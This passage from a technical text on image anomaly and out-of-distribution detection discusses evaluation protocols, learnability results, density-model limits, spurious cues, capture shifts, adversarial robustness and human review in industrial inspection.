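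Lee and Kang used 11 public classifiers trained on ImageNet and trained six network architectures on CIFAR-100. They tested the ImageNet classifiers with five abnormal datasets and the CIFAR-100 networks with six. They fitted each detector in two ways and scored both versions on the same images. In the usual protocol, they fitted the detector on half of the abnormal dataset and scored it on the other half. In the held-out protocol, they fitted it on all the abnormal datasets except the one used for scoring. The table shows the average AUROC in percent.

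| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the dataset used for scoring | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Weights for 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Weights for all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

Fitting weights for all the features seems to improve detection on CIFAR-100 by almost 14 points, but on an unfamiliar abnormal dataset, the same kind of detector does 6 points worse than one with nothing fitted. On ImageNet, about a quarter of the apparent gain remains.

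The geometry explains why. A linear detector learns the direction in which an abnormal dataset lies from the normal data. Suppose one abnormal dataset lies 3 units to the right of the normal data and another lies 3 units above. A detector fitted on the first looks only to the right, so it separates that dataset by 3 units and the second by none. In general, Lee and Kang calculate the lost separation as

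$$\|\Delta\|\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the displacement of the new dataset from the normal data and $\theta$ is the angle between that displacement and the average displacement of the other abnormal datasets. Here $\theta$ is 90 degrees, so the whole 3 units are lost. Across 274 combinations of classifier and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured loss.

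In another experiment they fitted detectors on 13 numbers derived from the distances between an image and the class centres. Sorting the distances first, which removes the information about which class each one belongs to, reduced the gap between the two protocols on ImageNet from 11.5 points to 2.3. The detectors had apparently learned which known classes a dataset tends to resemble, and that is of little use on a different dataset.

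None of these detectors was trained on normal data alone, so the numbers do not carry over directly to one-class classifiers. A one-class developer can still face a milder form of the problem by trying many features, alterations or stopping times on the same few faults. In the study, choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no inflation on either benchmark, and choosing it on the dataset used for scoring added only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

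The held-out protocol is easy to copy. MVTec AD has eight kinds of cable defect, so a developer can choose the settings using seven of them, test on the eighth, and repeat for each kind. In the one-versus-rest test, researchers can likewise tune on some of the abnormal classes and report results on the others.

### Checking a reported result

- Look for every use of abnormal images, including pretraining, choosing settings, stopping training and setting the threshold.
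- Check whether the simple baselines had the same preprocessing and the same amount of tuning as the new method.
- Find the share of abnormal inputs in the test set, then recalculate the share of real alarms for the share expected in use.
- Ask for the detection rate at an affordable false-alarm rate, and for the number of normal examples used to set the threshold.
- Prefer results on kinds of abnormal input that played no part in development, and read the scores for each class or product as well as the average.
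- Before relying on the threshold, measure false alarms on normal inputs collected later, under the conditions in which the detector will run.

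## Abnormal inputs that the features do not separate

Testing a detector on several kinds of fault can reveal that it misses one, but careful work with the normal data alone cannot rule out such misses. Suppose two factories both photograph good cables at positions 0, 8 and 16, with no bare wire. In the first, the faulty cables are the two damaged cables from before, at (4, 3) and (12, 3). In the second, the faulty cables have slipped off their clips to (4, 0) and (12, 0). The training images are identical, so the same training procedure gives both factories the same detector. With map C and the distance from the centre as the score, its AUROC is 100% in the first factory and 33% in the second.

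A nearest-neighbour rule with a very small threshold would catch both kinds of fault, but it would fail in a third factory, where good cables can lie anywhere and the first three happened to lie at 0, 8 and 16. Normal data alone therefore can't guarantee dispersion, and any guarantee requires an assumption about the abnormal inputs.

### Which assumptions bring guarantees back

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend their 2022 conference paper on this limit. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of normal examples grows, at a rate that holds for every allowed combination of normal and abnormal distributions. One-class classification is the case with a single normal class.

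Detection is not learnable if every combination is allowed. One reason is overlap, meaning that some inputs could be either normal or abnormal. If $\alpha$ is the share of abnormal inputs, learnability requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every $\alpha$, where $R^{\text{in}}$ is a rule's error on normal inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ its error on abnormal ones and $R^{\alpha}$ its error on the mixture. Accepting everything gives no errors on normal inputs, and rejecting everything gives none on abnormal inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is zero only if one rule makes no mistakes on the mixture, which overlap prevents. Intuitively, the best treatment of an ambiguous input depends on how common abnormal inputs are, and normal examples don't contain that information.

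Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, detection is not learnable, under mild conditions, when the set of rules has a finite VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have one. In ordinary supervised learning, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning to succeed. A similar theorem covers AUROC, so a better threshold would not help.

One-class detection is learnable if the number of possible inputs is finite and the set of rules contains almost every possible rule. The simplest successful algorithm accepts only inputs it has seen before. The number of possible CIFAR-10 images is finite but has about 7,400 digits, so this guarantee has no practical use.

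*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) also considers a weaker kind of success, in which the algorithm eventually finds a good rule but nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. The table shows which assumptions are enough.

| Assumption about normal and abnormal inputs | Learnable eventually | Learnable with a number of examples fixed in advance |
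|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| They are more than a fixed distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two distributions has a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No |

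Their basic algorithm accepts an input only if the assumptions and the training examples rule out its being abnormal. If the gap is $\tau$, it accepts everything within $\tau$ of a training example, which is the nearest-neighbour rule. In the original measurements, cables with 3 mm of bare wire lie 3 mm from the line of good ones, so good cables spaced 4 mm apart would cover the line. With the same radius, covering a region 16 mm wide in each of ten dimensions would take at least seven million examples.

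The gap has to exist in the space where the detector measures distances, and map A eliminates it there. A developer also has to know $\tau$, which is a property of the abnormal inputs.

Fang and colleagues have a result closer to something a developer can act on. With finitely many possible normal distributions, detection is learnable if and only if each one has a single rule that does nearly as well as possible both on its normal inputs and on every kind of abnormal input that might accompany them. In the first two factories, rejecting both bare wire and cables off their clips is such a rule. Finding this rule requires a list of the possible faults.

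### A perfect density model would not settle it

Defining abnormal inputs as improbable ones does not remove the need for such assumptions. Generative models can give unfamiliar images high likelihoods, as Glow did with house numbers. Errors in the models might explain this, but Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that the problem remains even when the model's density is the true one.

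Density depends on the units and coordinates used to measure the data. If an invertible change of representation stretches the space around a point by some factor, it divides the density there by that factor. The same factor appears in the volume term of a normalizing flow.

Suppose the diameter *x* of a good wire, on a scale from 0 to 1, has probability density 2*x*. A diameter of 0.9 has nine times the density of a diameter of 0.1. If the factory records the square of the diameter, which is proportional to the cross-section, every wire has the same density. If it records the fourth power, which is proportional to the bending stiffness, the wire with diameter 0.1 has 81 times the density of the wire with diameter 0.9. The wires are the same in all three cases, and each measurement can be converted into the others without loss.

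Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can make the density uniform, or make it rank inputs in almost any order. Testing whether an input's density is typical, rather than high, has the same weakness. They conclude that density-based detection rests on strong, unstated assumptions that developers should make explicit. The choice of feature extractor is one such assumption, since it determines which differences count as large.

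### Missing information and swamped information

A feature extractor can fail because it discards the difference between normal and abnormal inputs, as map A does. It can also fail because it keeps that difference along with so much other information that ordinary variation hides it. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, call features of this second kind over-expressive.

Their model is the earlier example of *d* independent Gaussian features with a shift in only one of them, here of size $\Delta$. If the threshold lies *y* standard deviations above the mean score of normal inputs, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by approximately

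$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{4\pi d}}\,e^{-y^2/2}$$

for large *d*. Quadrupling the number of features therefore halves the advantage over random guessing. With a shift of five standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector catches about 95% of abnormal inputs with 10 features, half of them with 100, and 9% with 3,072.

Reiss and colleagues found the same pattern in medical records of people with and without diabetes. They added eight measurements one at a time, most relevant first. Nearest-neighbour detection improved up to the fourth measurement and got worse with each one after that. Choosing the order required knowing which measurements matter for diabetes, and a one-class developer may not know this.

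The same features were scored in two ways to test whether they lack the information needed to detect abnormal inputs, or contain it but other information swamps it. The scores came from the usual nearest-neighbour rule and from a linear classifier trained with labelled abnormal examples, which can learn which directions matter. The table shows AUROC in percent for photographs of faces. CSI is trained only on the normal images, while DINO is a pretrained network.

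| What makes a face abnormal | CSI, nearest neighbours | CSI, with labels | DINO, nearest neighbours | DINO, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different person | 83.2 | 85.2 | 100 | 100 |
| A different expression | 53.8 | 66.0 | 60.0 | 89.2 |
| A different beard style | 50.8 | 87.8 | 60.6 | 94.2 |

DINO's features contain most of the information about expressions and beards, but it barely affects nearest-neighbour distances. CSI's features seem to have lost much of the information about expressions, since the AUROC reaches only 66% even with labels.

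In use, both failures look the same: the detector gives an ordinary score to a fault that an inspector sees at once. To tell them apart, the developer can collect some of the missed faults and train a linear classifier on part of them. If it recognises the rest, the features are usable and only the distance needs changing. Otherwise the developer needs different features. Testing on faults left out of training is essential, because with thousands of features a linear classifier can separate a few examples by chance.

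Removing irrelevant variation helps only if the developer knows what is irrelevant. In a version of the test where several values were normal, training with expression labels gave an AUROC of 70.8% for unusual expressions, compared with 55.3% for training with identity labels. *Language-Assisted Feature Transformation for Anomaly Detection* (2025) lets the user name irrelevant attributes in words and removes them from CLIP's features. This assumes that text can describe the attributes, and hair colour is easier to describe than a slight change in a cable's surface.

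Newer results are mixed on whether larger networks are worse. *RangeAD* (2026) checks whether an input's activations in an existing classifier fall within their usual ranges. Its AUROC peaked at 750 neurons per layer and then declined slightly, while the classifier's own accuracy kept improving beyond 1,000. SubspaceAD did very well with a very large network, perhaps because it scores only what the main directions of normal variation cannot explain, which protects it from some of the swamping. In the model by Reiss and colleagues, every feature varies equally, so there are no main directions. The finding that position dominates DINOv3's features fits their warning better, since removing the positional directions improved detection.

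### Spurious cues

A detector can also separate normal from abnormal test images well by using a property unrelated to the fault. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) introduces FCDD, a detector that computes its anomaly score from a heatmap of the image, which shows the areas that raised the score. In one experiment, the normal class was ImageNet pictures and the abnormal class was horses from a public photograph collection. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a watermark in the lower left corner, and on some of these the heatmap gave high scores to the watermark and low scores to the horse. Bars and fences also scored highly, because many of the horses were jumping or standing in enclosures.

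FCDD saw the horse images during training, so this experiment doesn't show what a detector learns from normal images alone. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested that case in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, using a nearest-neighbour detector on the pixels of images of five MVTec AD products. Its F1, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.92, but part of each image's anomaly score came from fine pixel noise in the background.

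They then replaced the image-shrinking software with a better method that smooths out this noise. F1 fell to 0.80, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore's F1 also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Better images can make a detector worse if its threshold was set for noisier ones. Suppose noise adds 5 to every score and a defect adds 3, so good products score 5, defective ones score 8, and the threshold is 6.5. If smoothing cuts the noise to 1 and the threshold stays the same, defective products score 4 and pass.

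Blurring the images before scoring removed most of the dependence on the software. The pixel detector then scored 0.94 with the old software and 0.93 with the new, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96. We had to know that the noise was irrelevant to choose this remedy. In a product whose faults are hairline cracks, blurring could remove the fault as well.

Pretrained features can encode spurious cues from their original training. Kauffmann and colleagues found that a network pretrained on medical images gave two X-rays of COVID-19 patients similar features largely because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on those features wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative images from one of the two sources. That classifier used labels, but a one-class detector built on the same features would rely on the same distances.

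A detector that relies on a spurious cue may perform perfectly until somebody updates the camera software or moves a printed label. Developers can look at heatmaps for correct decisions as well as wrong ones, since the cue produces correct decisions during testing. They can also change something harmless, such as the resizing method, and check whether the scores change.

### When normal products start to look different

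The appearance of good products changes gradually over the years. Weatherly and Lin list temperature, humidity, lighting, worn tools and new batches of material among the causes. A detector that measures distance from old normal images reports all of these changes as abnormal.

Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors on products with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They left some test images unchanged and darkened or zoomed out the others, which does not affect whether the parts are correct. The detectors that compare images with normal ones lost between 9.7 and 34.1 points of AUROC. Two of the strongest fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and from 96.4% to 62.3%. Many altered pictures of good products received higher anomaly scores than the median unaltered picture of a faulty product.

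A detector may do worse under new conditions because they have destroyed the information that separates faults from good products, or because its stored normal images are out of date. These causes need different remedies. To tell them apart, Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026), in *Renormaly*, ran a nearest-neighbour detector on four pretrained networks, using photographs of real objects under changed conditions. They then rebuilt the detector's set of normal images with 16 good images from the new conditions. The table covers the conditions in which the detector had lost at least 5 points before the rebuild.

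| Network | Average AUROC points lost | Median share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 19.9 | 95% |
| DINOv2 | 39.8 | 93% |
| CLIP | 45.2 | 99% |
| WideResNet-50 | 41.2 | 93% |

The rebuilt detector recovered at least half of the loss in 39 of 40 cases, so the features mostly still contained the information. Cao and colleagues also show when rebuilding must fail. If a dirty lens adds 1 mm to the bare-wire reading of every cable, the detector can learn the shift from new normal images and allow for it. If reflections add a different amount to each cable, anywhere from 0 to 5 mm, a reading of 3 mm could come from a good cable or a damaged one, and no set of new normal images can help the detector tell which.

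Comparisons between benchmarks are harder to interpret. *SPARC* (2026) cites an image-level AUROC for PatchCore of 99.1% on MVTec AD and 71.0% on a benchmark with changes in background, lighting and viewpoint, but warns that the two benchmarks also differ in products, defects and difficulty.

Efe and Temizel tried to avoid comparing images with stored ones. A person describes the product, a language model proposes changes that would violate the description, and an image editor applies them to normal pictures. People check the results, and a classifier then learns to tell the edited pictures from the originals. Trained without any darkened or zoomed-out images, it reached 93.2% on the unchanged test and 92.5% on the altered one. The method lost a few points on unchanged images. Efe and Temizel simulated the darkening and zooming in software and make no claim about real changes.

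In a factory, this failure shows up as a rising share of false alarms. The obvious response is to add verified good images from the new conditions, and 16 images take little time to check. Updating the set automatically would be risky, because a worn cutting tool can change a cable's appearance harmlessly at first and damage the insulation later, and the images alone do not show when the damage begins.

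### Inputs altered on purpose

The two-factory problem is worst when an attacker knows the detector, because the attacker can choose abnormal inputs that fall in the accepted region.

In an early test, Ruff and colleagues trained Deep SVDD on 780 photographs of stop signs, then tested it on 270 ordinary stop signs and 20 deliberately altered in ways that fool image classifiers. Deep SVDD's AUROC was 80.3%, against 79.1% for an autoencoder, 73.8% for an isolation forest and 67.5% for an OC-SVM.

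With only 20 altered images, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 5 points. The sampling error, by a standard formula, is around 6 points. The reported spread of 2.8 points covers only differences between ten training runs on the same images, so the lead over the autoencoder is weak evidence of a real difference. The high-scoring images also included ordinary signs that were badly cropped or photographed from odd angles. All the detectors were tested on the same 20 images, so the test does not show what happens when the alterations target a particular detector.

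Later tests of that case had much worse results. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* tests a nearest-neighbour detector on unchanged DINOv2 features with four normal images per product. On MVTec AD, altering images by at most 3% of the brightness range made good products score as more abnormal than faulty ones. A defence that takes the median score over slightly shifted copies, and corrects the features with a small trained network, recovered about 27 points of image-level AUROC across three industrial datasets. It reduced AUROC on unaltered images by at most about 3 points, and it remained effective against attacks designed to counter it.

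*Killing it with Zero-Shot* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that existing detectors often fail under attack. Its nearest-neighbour detector did much better, using ImageNet features from a network trained to resist alterations. *RODEO* (2025) trains a detector on both generated outliers and altered images, and beat earlier methods by a large margin under strong attacks in the one-versus-rest test.

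Part of the weakness may be avoidable. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, found that small one-class networks learn fragile features such as texture, which do not always help with the task. Removing these features might reduce accuracy only slightly, unlike in ordinary classification, where fragile features are often useful.

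Monitoring the scores will not reveal an attack that successfully hides a fault, because the faulty product gets a normal score. Attacks that make good products look faulty cause a burst of false alarms. A cable factory can mostly rely on controlling access to its cameras and image files. The developer of a phone that checks its owner's face cannot control access in this way, and so needs to measure robustness directly.

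### Labels, second detectors and human review

A detector can learn which differences matter from a few labelled faults. FCDD reached a pixel-level AUROC of 92% on MVTec AD with artificial anomalies. Adding one real example of each defect type, three to eight images per product with the damaged area marked, raised it to 96%. The score rose from 81% to 97% on pills and from 90% to 93% on cables. The test images contained the same types of defect as the added examples, so these gains may not carry over to new types.

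A second detector helps when it fails on different inputs. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, suggest combining models of different kinds so that they make up for each other's structural weaknesses. If two detectors each miss 30% of faults independently, only 9% escape both. But if each has a 5% false-alarm rate, together they would reject nearly 10% of good cables. Two detectors built on the same pretrained network will probably share many of their misses, so a pixel-based or reconstruction-based detector is a better partner for a DINOv2 detector than a second one.

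Human review usually covers only the inputs that the detector flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. Inspectors also need to examine a random sample of accepted products. For example, if a cable factory's inspectors check 300 accepted cables and find no fault, the factory can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted cables are faulty. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cables with no fault. Any fault they find becomes a labelled example.
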